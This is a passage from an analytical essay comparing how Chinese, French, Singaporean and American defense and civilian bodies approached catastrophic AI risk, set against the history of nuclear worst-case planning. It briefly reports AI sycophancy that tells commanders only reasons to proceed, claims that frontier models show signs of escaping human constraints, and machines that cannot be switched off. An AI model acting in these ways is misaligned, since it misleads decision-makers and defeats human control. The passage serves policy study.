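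At the UN talks in Geneva in April 2018, China's delegation said it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It defined these as weapons that are lethal, operate without human intervention during the entire task, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A machine that nobody can stop and that keeps expanding its own abilities is close to what people mean by loss of control. But Kania noted that no military appeared to want a weapon it could not switch off, so the ban would have left the PLA free to develop nearly everything it was working on.

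Chinese defense journals contain much more worry about military AI than the official record does. Bresnick's study covers 130 articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrates on 59 that discuss obstacles to military AI. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, and staff of defense companies and research organizations wrote another 16. Many of the authors distrusted the technology and feared that unreliable systems could kill civilians, fire on their own side, or start or widen a war.

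*Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews more than 50 Chinese articles. The vast majority of their authors feared that faster operations and leaving decisions to machines could make a conflict escalate out of control. Some thought AI would make a conventional war more likely to turn nuclear. These fears depart notably from established Chinese military theory, which holds that Beijing can control a crisis and even benefit from it. None of the articles is authoritative, and Bresnick saw no sign that the official guidance was about to change.

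These writers are also easy to misread. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's center for international security, CISS, reports that Chinese literature has no established definition of "loss of control" for AI. The ordinary Chinese word, *shikong*, covers both a thing that stops working according to the rules and people who lose their hold on it. An officer who warns of *shikong* may mean a drone that ignores its orders or a machine with goals of its own. Most of the passages Bresnick describes fit the example of the drone better.

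The more official military statements emphasize keeping commanders in charge. Most of the writers covered in CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* expect people to command autonomous systems, above all at the strategic level, and many draw on the Maoist teaching that people decide wars. Kania also suggests a political reason. The Communist Party insists on "absolute command" of the army, and its leaders may be as unwilling to give that up to a machine as to a general. Kania thought it almost certain that Xi Jinping would stay in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons.

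The PLA's newspaper has also covered newer kinds of AI. In January 2025 it published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025). According to the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP, the PLA's newspaper later published an article on AI sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. The article warned that a commander who asks such a system about a plan might get only reasons to go ahead. A similar worry about AI advisers had come up at RAND's workshops in 2017.

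Jiang Bin, a Chinese defense ministry spokesman, went further than any of these writers on March 11, 2026, when he said that unrestricted military use of AI could lead to "technological runaway" and that the disaster in the film *The Terminator* might become real. The defense ministry's *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI* gives the statement in Chinese and English. Jiang was answering a question about the American military, so the remark was partly an attack on a rival. The commitment that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control appears only in the English version, which is meant for foreigners, so it is poor evidence of what Chinese officers have to do.

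China's civilian bodies have done more work resembling testing and regulation. The government signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023 and later issued a joint statement on AI governance with France, according to *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). The newsletter *AI Safety in China #26* reported that a think tank under the industry ministry runs safety tests for AI models, first launched in 2024, and has since added tests for deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse.

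Not all Chinese civilian experts consider the problem urgent. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report from a large state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but gave it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The White House council reached a similar conclusion in 2016. Chinese legislation has also moved slowly. According to *AI Safety in China #23*, a revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements.

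In September 2026 China published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, said in an interview that the framework explicitly names loss of control and malicious use (Zhang, 2026, *Miailhe: If AI Has a 20 Percent Chance of Destroying Humanity, What Should We Do?*). He also thought that China and the United States should start by agreeing on how to detect and respond to AI incidents.

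The economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, announced its own plans on November 3. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its department for innovation and high technology, promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law and on safety standards covering an AI system's whole life. The agency would also support regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out products under supervision, and would push developers to report safety incidents and vulnerabilities. These measures are useful against many kinds of failure, but according to Zhou (2026), *How to Respond to the Risk of AI Replacing Jobs?*, the social dangers Wang discussed at most length were lost jobs, discrimination, deepfakes, invasions of privacy and emotional dependence on chatbots. Caixin reported the next day that China still had no national law devoted to AI (*China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive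 AI Legislation*, 2026).

Thirteen days after Wang spoke, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a much starker essay, Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. The same paragraph also covers the other dangers, including automated attacks on water and power systems, and military command software that leaves less time for decisions and could turn an error into a wider conflict.

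The essay belongs to neither side of the comparison, since *Qiushi* is a Party journal and the Party stands above both the army and the ministries. Its proposals are milder than its warning. Qing Yuan recommended better warning and emergency systems and clear safety limits, but suggested that countries cooperate first on less sensitive matters such as disaster relief and public health. Qing Yuan also objected to countries stretching the idea of national security to cover AI in general, and connected this with export controls. Jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, cautioned that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy, and noted that it does not call for slowing down.

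Two months earlier, the Straits Times opinion column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) had described a different mood in Beijing. It argued that the government was less afraid of rogue AI than of people using AI to tear society apart, and that it had rejected Silicon Valley's warnings as "fearmongering". Both accounts could be true, since different offices in a large state may hold different views. One essay, even from a prominent publisher, is therefore not enough to establish what China's government believes.

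In China, military writers led the discussion of accidents and escalation, publishing well before the civilian steps of 2023. Civilian bodies led on loss of control in the stricter sense, building the tests and writing the frameworks, and the military followed. The order is similar to the American one, with the large exception that the PLA has published nothing like Directive 3000.09. China's leaders have agreed to some limits. After Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" for AI, and the US Treasury secretary said the two had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions, according to jacquesthibs. China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little.

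### France: science fiction for the armed forces

In 2019, France's defense ministry started the Red Team Défense, a group of science fiction authors, screenwriters and illustrators who imagine future threats for the armed forces. Emmanuel Chiva, then head of the ministry's innovation agency, launched the program, and Université PSL, a Paris university, ran the creative work. Scientists and military experts helped with the scripts. The stories are set between 2030 and 2060, according to *The French army's Red Team program* (Michaud, 2025).

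Roussié, Denis-Rémis and Colas (2022), who were involved in the program, explained its purpose in *La Red Team Défense*, published in a public-policy journal. They observed that the ministry has to protect the country while working with long engineering cycles and the constraints of military planning, so it must make guesses about the distant future, which are often wrong. Novelists are no better at prediction than officers, but they may suggest possibilities that a planning staff would dismiss as absurd.

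The early scenarios include *P-Nation* and *Barbary Pirates 3.0*. In another, according to Université PSL, soldiers must contain the effects of a "green Chernobyl". The program revealed its last two scenarios at the Banque de France in June 2023. One describes a struggle for money and power in space. In the other, an implant puts skills directly into people's brains, letting someone raise an enormous army very quickly. The ministry's summary, *Menaces du futur* (2023), gives the theme as mass, immediate access to skills.

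None of these stories is announced as being about AI that escapes its operators. The implant story is about human soldiers, but it comes closest to a catastrophic AI risk because it involves a technology that suddenly gives many people dangerous abilities. People have the same worry about AI and biological weapons. Some of the Red Team's work is confidential, so its writers may have given the armed forces an AI scenario that the public has never seen.

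On the public record, France's defense ministry led in imagining strange futures but did no work on catastrophic AI risk. Its case shows that an office can produce many frightening scenarios over four years without including this one. A researcher at the Oslo peace institute PRIO made a different criticism, that there was almost no critical debate about the scenario project's possible effects on democracy and on relations between soldiers and civilians.

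### Singapore: a defense method moves to the prime minister's office

In the 1980s a deputy secretary in Singapore's defense ministry wrote a paper suggesting that the government try scenario planning, as the oil company Royal Dutch Shell practiced it. The official recalls this in the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Conversations for the Future*. Scenario planners describe several quite different futures and ask whether present plans would work in each, rather than trying to forecast the most likely one.

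The ministry tried scenario planning because it bought weapons on a cycle of 10 to 15 years and had to decide what to order long before it knew whom it might have to fight, according to RSPRC's *The 30-Year History of Singapore's Foresight Planning*. The experiment began in the late 1980s. In 1995 the government set up a Scenario Planning Office under the prime minister to do this planning for every ministry, and renamed it the Strategic Policy Office in 2003. The Centre for Strategic Futures, the think tank that now leads the work, dates from 2009, according to its page *Who We Are*.

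Singapore also built a system to catch surprises early. From 2004, its Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning program collected small clues to changes that may become important, which futurists call weak signals. The idea, the centre's founder told the Brunswick Review (2014), was that the country would be surprised "time and again" and that many agencies should think about this together. According to Kuah, a strategist at the centre, the work moved over three decades from defense and security toward social questions and people's hopes for the country.

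Singapore's defense ministry developed a habit of long-range thinking before the rest of the government did, and civilians were able to take it over. This history isn't about AI, but by the time frontier models arrived, the prime minister's office had been doing this work for more than a quarter of a century.

Singapore's visible work on catastrophic AI risk is civilian. Its AI safety institute published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* in July 2026. The document is a research agenda and does not bind companies or armies. It sets out what scientists should study to make AI trustworthy and secure, with a separate section on how to assess the risk of losing control. Singapore's defense ministry had led on the method, but it has no comparable public document on loss of control.

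## Does a habit of planning for the worst explain early defense interest?

Governments pay military planners to prepare for attacks that will probably never come. A science ministry can drop a failed project and fund another, but a defense ministry that fails to anticipate a surprise attack may be unable to recover. This suggests that defense establishments took an early interest in the dangers of AI because their people learn worst-case planning, which means choosing actions by how they fare in the most damaging plausible scenario rather than by the average outcome.

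The explanation is most convincing for dangers that have no track record. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so officials who are used to working from data tend to wait. Defense planners have spent large budgets since the 1940s preparing for a nuclear exchange that has never happened, and they can discuss mass death without seeming eccentric. When AI became a worry, they only had to add it to the disasters they already planned for.

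If that is right, though, it is odd that civilian departments were the first to deal with loss of control, the AI danger with the least precedent.

### Where the habit came from

In 1942, physicists working on the American atomic bomb considered whether it might burn up the atmosphere. Edward Teller had suggested that the explosion could be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread around the world. Hans Bethe dismissed the idea at once. Arthur Compton took it more seriously and, according to the writer Pearl Buck, told Robert Oppenheimer that work on the bomb should stop if there was even the slightest chance of this happening.

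Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, set out the full calculation in a secret report in 1946. They compared the energy that fusion would add with the energy that the air would lose as radiation, and found that the losses were larger at every temperature they considered. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell as the temperature rose, to about 1.6 at the highest temperatures, but no bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to reach those temperatures. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

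The report came a year after the first nuclear test, which was in July 1945. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* explains that physicists already knew ignition was impossible by then, and that Enrico Fermi was joking when he took bets on it. The weapons laboratory at Los Alamos went on to study slower kinds of global harm. Reines (1947) estimated in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* how many atomic bombs it would take to contaminate the air.

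After the war, the Air Force paid RAND to think about future conflicts. In 1952 three RAND analysts studied the coming hydrogen bomb and concluded that using such weapons against cities on both sides would amount to "national suicide". Their findings reached President Truman, according to *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004).

Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, made this kind of thinking famous. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he published a table estimating how long the economy would take to recover from different numbers of American deaths, from one year after 2 million deaths to a century after 160 million. Many readers found the table monstrous. Kahn argued that people who regard every nuclear war as the end of the world have no reason to prepare for the less terrible ones. He also imagined a Doomsday Machine, a computer that would destroy all human life if the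 enemy attacked, and rejected it partly because nobody could control it.

War games made worst-case planning part of ordinary military work. One team plays the enemy and looks for the move that will hurt the other side most. Game theory, which RAND did much to develop, supports this approach when one player gains whatever the other loses. Each player should then plan for the opponent's best reply, because a competent opponent will find it. The mathematical case for assuming the worst is much weaker for accidents, such as an asteroid strike or a software fault, because no opponent is choosing the moment when a country is weakest.

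The Office of Net Assessment also inherited some of RAND's habits, since its first director, Andrew Marshall, came from RAND. But the office fits the hypothesis less well than war games do, because it studied a rival's weaknesses as well as its strengths, partly to avoid exaggerating what the rival could do.

### How the rule works in numbers

Suppose an accident would cost a country $1 trillion, and experts put its probability between 0.01 and 1 percent. The government could prevent it with certainty for $6 billion.

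An expected-value test multiplies the loss by its probability. If the range is measured in powers of ten, its midpoint is 0.1 percent and the expected loss is $1 billion. Spending $6 billion to avoid that loss looks wasteful, so the government refuses. It also refuses at the ordinary midpoint of about 0.5 percent, where the expected loss is just over $5 billion.

Under a worst-case test, the government would pay for prevention, because at the top of the probability range, 1 percent, the expected loss is $10 billion and prevention costs $6 billion. A stricter version ignores probability and compares only the worst outcomes, a loss of $1 trillion without prevention and $6 billion with it. Both versions favor paying here, but the stricter one would also have the government pay $900 billion for the same protection, even if the true chance of the accident were 0.01 percent and the expected loss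 only $100 million.

The sociologist Lee Clarke has defended a moderate form of the rule. In *Worst Cases*, Clarke (2005) objected to the view that worrying about unlikely events is irrational, and argued for more attention to consequences. In *Possibilistic thinking*, Clarke argues that large disasters are too rare to give a meaningful distribution to calculate from. "Possibilistic" thinking starts from what could happen and how bad it would be. Clarke wanted it to balance probabilistic thinking, not replace it. In the example, that might mean giving more weight to the 1 percent estimate because nobody has good grounds for choosing 0.1 percent.

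The best-known strict version is the "one percent doctrine", from the journalist Ron Suskind's 2006 book of that name. Suskind reported that after the September 11 attacks, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1 percent chance of Pakistani scientists helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. Treating a 1 percent chance as a certainty multiplies the weight of the danger by a hundred. A government that applied the doctrine to the $1 trillion accident would spend up to $1 trillion to avoid an expected loss of $10 billion.

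The security specialist Bruce Schneier thinks worst-case thinking is easy to parody. In *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010), he pointed out that a person could avoid all human contact because people sometimes hurt others. He also quoted the sociologist Frank Furedi, who wrote that such thinking "institutionalizes insecurity" and leaves people feeling defenseless. The objection is strong against the one percent doctrine, but it mostly doesn't apply to Clarke's version, which still takes likelihood into account.

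### When the worst case is a rival

A further problem with the strict rule matters more for AI. Preventing one disaster can make another more likely, and the rule doesn't tell planners which disasters to include. Suppose a government has to decide how quickly to deploy a powerful military AI system. The table gives its losses in arbitrary units.

| Choice | Nothing goes wrong | Its own AI fails badly | A rival gets ahead |
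|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy fast | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Test thoroughly first | 5 | 20 | 80 |

Planners who mainly fear that their own AI will fail compare a loss of 100 from deploying fast with 20 from thorough testing, and choose testing. Planners who mainly fear a rival's lead compare a loss of 10 from deploying fast with 80 from testing, and deploy fast. Planners who consider both dangers compare the largest loss for each option, 100 for deploying fast and 80 for testing, and choose testing. But if they come to believe that falling behind would mean a loss of 120 instead of 80, they will deploy fast under the same rule, although the AI is no more reliable than before.

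A worst-case planner may therefore be the most cautious person in a government or the most reckless. The hypothesis can explain early concern about AI catastrophe only if defense bodies apply the rule to dangers in general, not just to enemies. If they do, they should study catastrophes that involve no enemy, including those their own systems could cause. They should also stay cautious when competing with a rival, because a race does not make their own weapons safer.

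The ignition calculation fits the first two of these predictions very well. It is weaker evidence of caution under competition, even though the physicists were racing Germany, because it took only a few people's time and didn't delay the bomb. The later history of nuclear weapons has harder cases, in which taking a danger seriously would have required changing war plans or diverting money from new weapons.

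### The fires that planners left out

Throughout the Cold War, American planners calculated only the damage that nuclear weapons would do by blast, not fire. A nuclear explosion over a city gives off enough heat to start fires across a wide area, and the fires can merge into a firestorm. Lynn Eden, a historian of nuclear weapons at Stanford, estimated that a 300-kiloton bomb exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon would set 40 to 65 square miles ablaze. Burr reports Eden's "very conservative estimate" that fire doubles the damage modern nuclear weapons do.

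The planners were warned about fire. In its 1952 study, RAND said that a five-megaton bomb would probably cause a firestorm reaching four miles from the explosion. In 1960, when a joint staff under the Air Force's bomber commander drew up the first single plan for nuclear war, Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, told senior officers that there would certainly be many firestorms. George Kistiakowsky, the White House science adviser, complained to President Eisenhower that the staff had neglected fire and fallout, and that the result was "unnecessary and undesirable overkill". Eisenhower told an aide that Kistiakowsky's briefing had "frightened the devil out of me".

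The planning staff replied in June 1961 that firestorms "may or may not occur". In the 1980s the physicist Harold Brode and colleagues, working under a Pentagon contract, developed a way to predict fire damage about as reliably as blast damage. Vice Admiral Michael Colley, who considered fire damage a bonus ("To my mind, fire is gravy"), canceled the research in the early 1990s.

Eden attributes this to what she calls an organizational frame, a settled way of defining and solving problems. Air Force analysts had learned to measure blast during the bombing campaigns of the Second World War, so they built their methods around it and collected more data on it. Before one test in 1953, engineers made a house highly fire-resistant so they could measure the blast better.

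Worst-case planning may itself be part of the explanation. A planner who must ensure that a target is destroyed has to allow for rain, wind and buildings that don't burn, so the cautious assumption is that the fires won't spread. The same assumption is incautious for anyone estimating how many people the war would kill. By preparing for the worst case for their mission, the planners underestimated the catastrophe and ordered more weapons than they needed.

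Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who had studied nuclear targeting, criticized Eden's book in a review with the same title, *Whole World on Fire* (Zimmerman, 2005). He accused her of seeing a conspiracy where there was only inertia, and pointed out that reliable calculations of mass fires did not exist until the 1980s. Eden (2005) replied in *Book Review on Fire* that she had argued vigorously against attributing the omission to organizational interests, let alone to a conspiracy. In a response with the same title as Eden's reply, Zimmerman (2005) partly withdrew the charge and acknowledged her evidence that the targeting agencies had not changed for five decades, even when they received good new information.

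An organization that plans for the worst should care most about harms it can't yet calculate. The lack of reliable calculations is therefore a poor excuse for such an organization to ignore fire, though it is a fair reason for leaving fire out of a targeting formula in 1955.

### Nuclear winter

Smoke from those fires could also block sunlight around the world and cool the climate. This effect, called nuclear winter, is the closest historical parallel to loss of control over AI, because it would be a global disaster that no enemy intends and that a country's own weapons could cause.

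Scientists outside the defense establishment discovered nuclear winter. In 1981 *Ambio*, a journal of the Swedish Academy of Sciences, commissioned the chemist Paul Crutzen to write about damage to the ozone layer, and he and John Birks realized while writing the article that smoke might matter more. In December 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published estimates of near-darkness and freezing temperatures lasting up to several months. According to *Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2023), the government scientists responsible for understanding the effects of nuclear weapons had been completely unaware of the phenomenon. Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024) reports that the idea had never occurred even to Teller, who had once worried about igniting the atmosphere.

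Once they knew of the danger, defense scientists studied it quickly. By August 1983 a team at Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, had modeled a war with about 6,300 warheads. The team calculated that smoke could cut the light reaching the ground in the Northern Hemisphere by 90 percent or more and cool the continents by up to 30°C. The team stressed how uncertain its results were, but they broadly agreed with the outside scientists' findings.

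The Pentagon also paid for research, spending $400,000 in fiscal 1983 and planning to spend $2.5 million in fiscal 1986, according to *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985), a report that Congress had ordered from the secretary of defense. These sums were tiny in a defense budget of more than $250 billion, but the Pentagon was funding research within a year or so of the first warnings.

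The Pentagon did not apply worst-case planning to its war plans when it considered nuclear winter. Caspar Weinberger wrote that the Pentagon had very little confidence in anyone's ability to predict the cooling. The report quoted a Defense Science Board task force that could rule out neither months of freezing temperatures nor the absence of any long-term effect. Under a worst-case rule, that uncertainty would have been a reason to change the plans until someone could rule out the freezing. Weinberger instead concluded that existing policy was fundamentally sound and that the danger made the administration's weapons programs more urgent. He noted that officials had reached the same conclusion about every earlier global effect of nuclear war. Carl Sagan told a House hearing that the report would earn a D, or perhaps a C minus, as a graduate seminar paper, according to the Los Angeles Times'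 *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*.

Weinberger waited for better data about the climate, but he did use worst-case reasoning in one part of the report, on the Soviet Union. Some people argued that the fear of nuclear winter would deter a Soviet attack, so the United States could relax a little. Weinberger rejected this because nobody could be confident that Soviet leaders expected such a winter.

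Scouras and colleagues, who work at a Johns Hopkins laboratory with close ties to the military, give two reasons why American strategy has ignored nuclear winter. The first is that one country has limited ability to prevent it, because any other major nuclear power could cause it alone. The second, less openly discussed, is that whichever side fears nuclear winter more will hesitate more in a crisis, and its threats to retaliate will be less believable. Each side therefore wants only the other to worry about nuclear winter. Scouras and colleagues still think prudence requires the United States to reconsider its strategy, since deterrence may fail.

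This explanation contradicts the prediction that worst-case planners stay cautious under competition. In it, officials understand a danger but think that acting on it, or even appearing to believe in it, would help a rival. A government that thinks it is in an AI race could reason the same way about loss of control.

The Pentagon's defenders can point out that in the roughly twenty years before 1985, the number of American warheads fell by about 30 percent and their total explosive power by nearly three-quarters, which would have reduced the smoke from a nuclear war. Scouras and colleagues attribute such reductions to more accurate weapons, arms control and the end of the Cold War, not to concern about the climate.

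The science is still unsettled, so the skeptics of the 1980s may turn out to have been partly right. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review Congress ordered in the defense law for fiscal 2021, lists large uncertainties at every step, from how much of a modern city would burn to how high the smoke would rise. When the Academies presented the report, they advised researchers to concentrate less on extreme cases (Salem, 2025, *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*), which is sensible for improving a forecast but the opposite of worst-case planning.

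Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, found that researchers at universities and civilian agencies have generally supported the case for severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have generally doubted it. The early Livermore study is an exception. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interests have influenced their judgment, though a scientist with an interest in a conclusion can still be right. But the pattern is hard to reconcile with a defense culture that looks for the worst in everything, because the weapons scientists have generally been more optimistic than the civilian ones.

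### Accidents with the military's own weapons

Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, studied how well the American military avoided nuclear accidents. In 1993 he contrasted two theories of dangerous technology. Supporters of high reliability theory believe that a well-designed organization with backups, constant training and a strong safety culture can run hazardous systems almost without accidents. Supporters of the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accidents theory think that serious accidents are inevitable when a system is complex and "tightly coupled", meaning that a failure in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in.

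Sagan expected the military to do well on safety but found a record closer to Perrow's theory. He gives three reasons in *Limits of safety*: extra safety devices can share a hidden weakness, failures spread quickly, and the people involved have interests of their own that keep them from learning from near misses. On June 3, 1980, a faulty computer chip led American warning computers to report a massive Soviet missile attack. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014) reports that a B-52 bomber jettisoned two four-megaton bombs over North Carolina in 1961, and that a single low-voltage switch kept one of them from exploding.

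The armed services sometimes resisted safety measures. Engineers at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory outside the military chain of command, designed devices to stop a warhead from going off in a crash or a fire. Borrie writes that the Air Force resisted them in the 1970s because it preferred to spend its budget on new weapons. Sagan, in The American Scholar's *On the Brink*, adds that Air Force leaders feared a loss of readiness. These leaders were also planning for a worst case, in which the president ordered a launch and the weapon failed to work.

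The Air Force did eventually accept many of the devices, and the military made other improvements after accidents. In September 1980 a repairman in Arkansas dropped a socket about 70 feet down a missile silo. The socket pierced the fuel tank, and the missile exploded. The explosion threw the nine-megaton warhead 200 yards from the silo but did not detonate it. That accident and others led the military to adopt solid fuel and explosives that are harder to set off by mistake.

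More checks do not always help. In August 2007, a US Air Force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana because everyone who could have checked the missiles assumed that someone else had.

The best evidence on the other side is the Navy's submarine safety record. The nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank in April 1963 with all 129 people aboard, and the Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a program that certifies the design, materials and construction of every part that keeps water out. The Department of Defense counts 16 submarines lost outside combat from the start of the First World War to 1963. The Navy has lost only one since, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. The Navy also kept revising the program, and made 37 changes to the safety criteria in the first 11 years, according to an admiral's 2003 testimony reproduced by SpaceRef.

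Supporters of high reliability theory can also say that no American nuclear weapon has exploded by accident in more than eighty years, despite thousands of mishaps. This is a real achievement, but eighty years without a disaster is limited evidence about events that might happen once a century, and in North Carolina only one switch prevented an explosion.

SUBSAFE shows that a military service can put safety ahead of convenience for decades, even during an arms race. But the conditions were unusually favorable, because the Navy had 16 earlier losses to learn from, the people who died were its own sailors, and safer submarines were also better weapons. Engineers can protect military AI from many ordinary failures in the same way, because those failures will also recur and hurt the user, but they can't learn from repeated losses of control if the first one is permanent.

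### How the predictions fare on AI

The AI record looks much like the nuclear one. The 2012 directive shows that defense bodies studied a danger from their own systems when it threatened the mission, since a weapon that attacks the wrong target fails militarily as well as endangering people. They also studied hostile uses of AI early, as we would expect of organizations that run war games.

Defense establishments were much less interested in catastrophes that involved no enemy. The JASON panel dismissed fears of extinction in 2017, and RAND's specialists on nuclear war set superintelligence aside the following year. Danzig urged the military to plan for accidents, which would have been unnecessary if it already planned for every kind of worst case. Faced with competition, the Pentagon put speed ahead of caution in 2026.

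The nuclear cases are all American, and historians are more likely to write books about failures than about quiet successes, so these cases may make defense planners look worse than they are. Even so, the habit of planning for the worst explains early defense work on enemy attacks, misuse and escalation much better than it explains concern about AI that escapes control. Officials from a science ministry and a standards agency built the first offices to work on that danger, and nobody at either institution had been trained in Herman Kahn's style of worst-case planning.

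## What else could explain it?

A habit of planning for the worst explains only part of the record, and more ordinary factors could explain the rest. Defense ministries own the dangerous weapons, have large research budgets, and buy equipment that stays in service for decades. A few worried people may have happened to work for them, and frightening threats may help them get money. Civilian departments may also have had their own reasons to wait.

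### Responsibility for weapons

A defense ministry that buys an autonomous weapon has to answer to the government, the courts and the public if the weapon kills the wrong people, so its officials have a reason to write safety rules even if they never think about catastrophe. The dates fit this explanation well, because defense bodies led at every level on weapons accidents, which were clearly their job. They trailed civilian ministries on loss of control, which no institution was responsible for.

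An account by Eric Rosenbach, former chief of staff to Ashton Carter, who had signed the 2012 directive, also supports it. At a Harvard forum, Rosenbach said that the question of letting AI decide to kill had not been hard, because he could barely get Siri to find him a hamburger. He said the Pentagon put its position into policy "more than anything just to put at ease the people" who feared it was programming drones to bomb on their own, according to the transcript in the Belfer Center's *The Public Policy Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. This is one official's recollection, and the directive's testing rules are too detailed to be only reassurance. Still, his account suggests that the department was responding to critics much more than imagining worst-case outcomes.

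Self-driving cars help to separate the effect of an agency's responsibilities from the effect of its culture. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American car safety regulator, published guidance on automated vehicles in September 2016, and since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes involving them. The agency doesn't plan against an enemy or run war games. It acted because it is responsible for cars, just as the Pentagon is responsible for missiles.

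Responsibility is a poor guide to who will act on a danger that no agency has been assigned. A chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen could concern a health department, a commerce department, the police or an army, and nothing in their existing duties determines which will act. A defense ministry can also put its duty to equip its forces ahead of its duty to answer for accidents. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes a warning from the Senate that the Pentagon is combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a speed the directive "was not designed to contemplate".

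### Money and time

In the United States, civilian agencies spend more on AI research than the defense establishment does. Federal Budget IQ gives the plans for fiscal 2025. This weighs against the possibility that defense establishments were early simply because they had the money to study everything.

| Agency | Core AI research, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | $494 million |
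| DARPA | $314 million |
| National Institutes of Health | $309 million |
| Rest of the Defense Department | $233 million |
| Energy Department | $187 million |
| Agriculture Department | $104 million |

The four civilian agencies total $1,094 million, twice the $547 million for defense. NITRD separates "core" research, which is mainly about AI itself, from AI work inside other programs. The National Institutes of Health planned to spend another $808 million on that second kind of work, much more than on core research.

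These totals are rough. SCSP, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, complains that the government has no standardized, timely and accurate reporting of its AI research spending (SCSP, 2024). Public totals also leave out classified projects. Still, classified spending would have to be very large to reverse a two-to-one difference.

The military's advantage is clearer in total research funding. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal budget authority for R&D and R&D plant, by budget function* puts defense at $96.7 billion out of $188.6 billion in 2025, or 51 percent. The president's 2026 proposal would raise that share to 61 percent, mostly by shrinking civilian research. Funding for the National Science Foundation's computing directorate, which supports much of the country's academic AI research, would fall from $852 million to $345 million, according to the center's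 *Federal budget authority for General science and basic research*. The Congressional Research Service described the proposal as an apparent shift of research money from civilian agencies to the military.

The requests for weapons are much larger. The White House asked for $2.8 billion for AI research across all the reporting agencies, civilian and military, in fiscal 2026, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for one organization, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had received $225.9 million the year before. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that all but $1 billion of this depended on Congress passing a separate budget bill. The group develops and tests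 drones, so the request is weak evidence about research into AI's dangers.

Money does not explain who studied AI risk first. If it did, the National Science Foundation should have been well ahead of IARPA and the Pentagon, and it was not. The early studies also cost very little. The Gladstone report cost $250,000, which any large civilian agency could have afforded in 2016.

Long planning periods are a more plausible advantage. The B-52 bomber first flew in 1952, and the Air Force expects to keep it into the 2050s, so people who buy aircraft have to plan decades ahead. Security research agencies also have some freedom to look ahead. Jason Matheny, then director of IARPA, told the Harvard forum that the agency's research took five to ten years to produce results and that IARPA could work on problems that were not yet priorities for the intelligence agencies.

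If long planning periods explained the early engagement, defense officials should have been more interested in superintelligence than they were. Most experts in the 2010s put human-level AI decades away, which is within the normal planning range of an air force that keeps a bomber for a century. Civilian agencies can plan far ahead too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses American power reactors for 40 years and can renew the licenses for 20 more, but it did not take up AI early.

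### Jason Matheny's career

In 2017 JASON dismissed the fear of extinction in its advice to the Pentagon's research office, while Allen and Chan, writing for Matheny at IARPA, took it seriously. If a shared culture of worst-case planning explained the concern, the two offices should have been about equally worried. Matheny may explain the difference, because he had studied human extinction before he worked in intelligence.

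Matheny began in public health. According to RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), he was working on HIV prevention in India when he heard that scientists had made the polio virus from scratch, and he started to worry that someone could do the same with smallpox. He kept coming across the name of Andrew Marshall, the director of the Office of Net Assessment, in his reading. He emailed Marshall, unsure whether the address was right, and Marshall invited him to meet in Washington.

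In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Matheny (2007) argued that preventing even a very unlikely extinction could be worth a great deal, because it would protect the value of all future lives. His expected-value reasoning comes from economics rather than war games. He used large asteroids to show how to estimate the cost-effectiveness of prevention.

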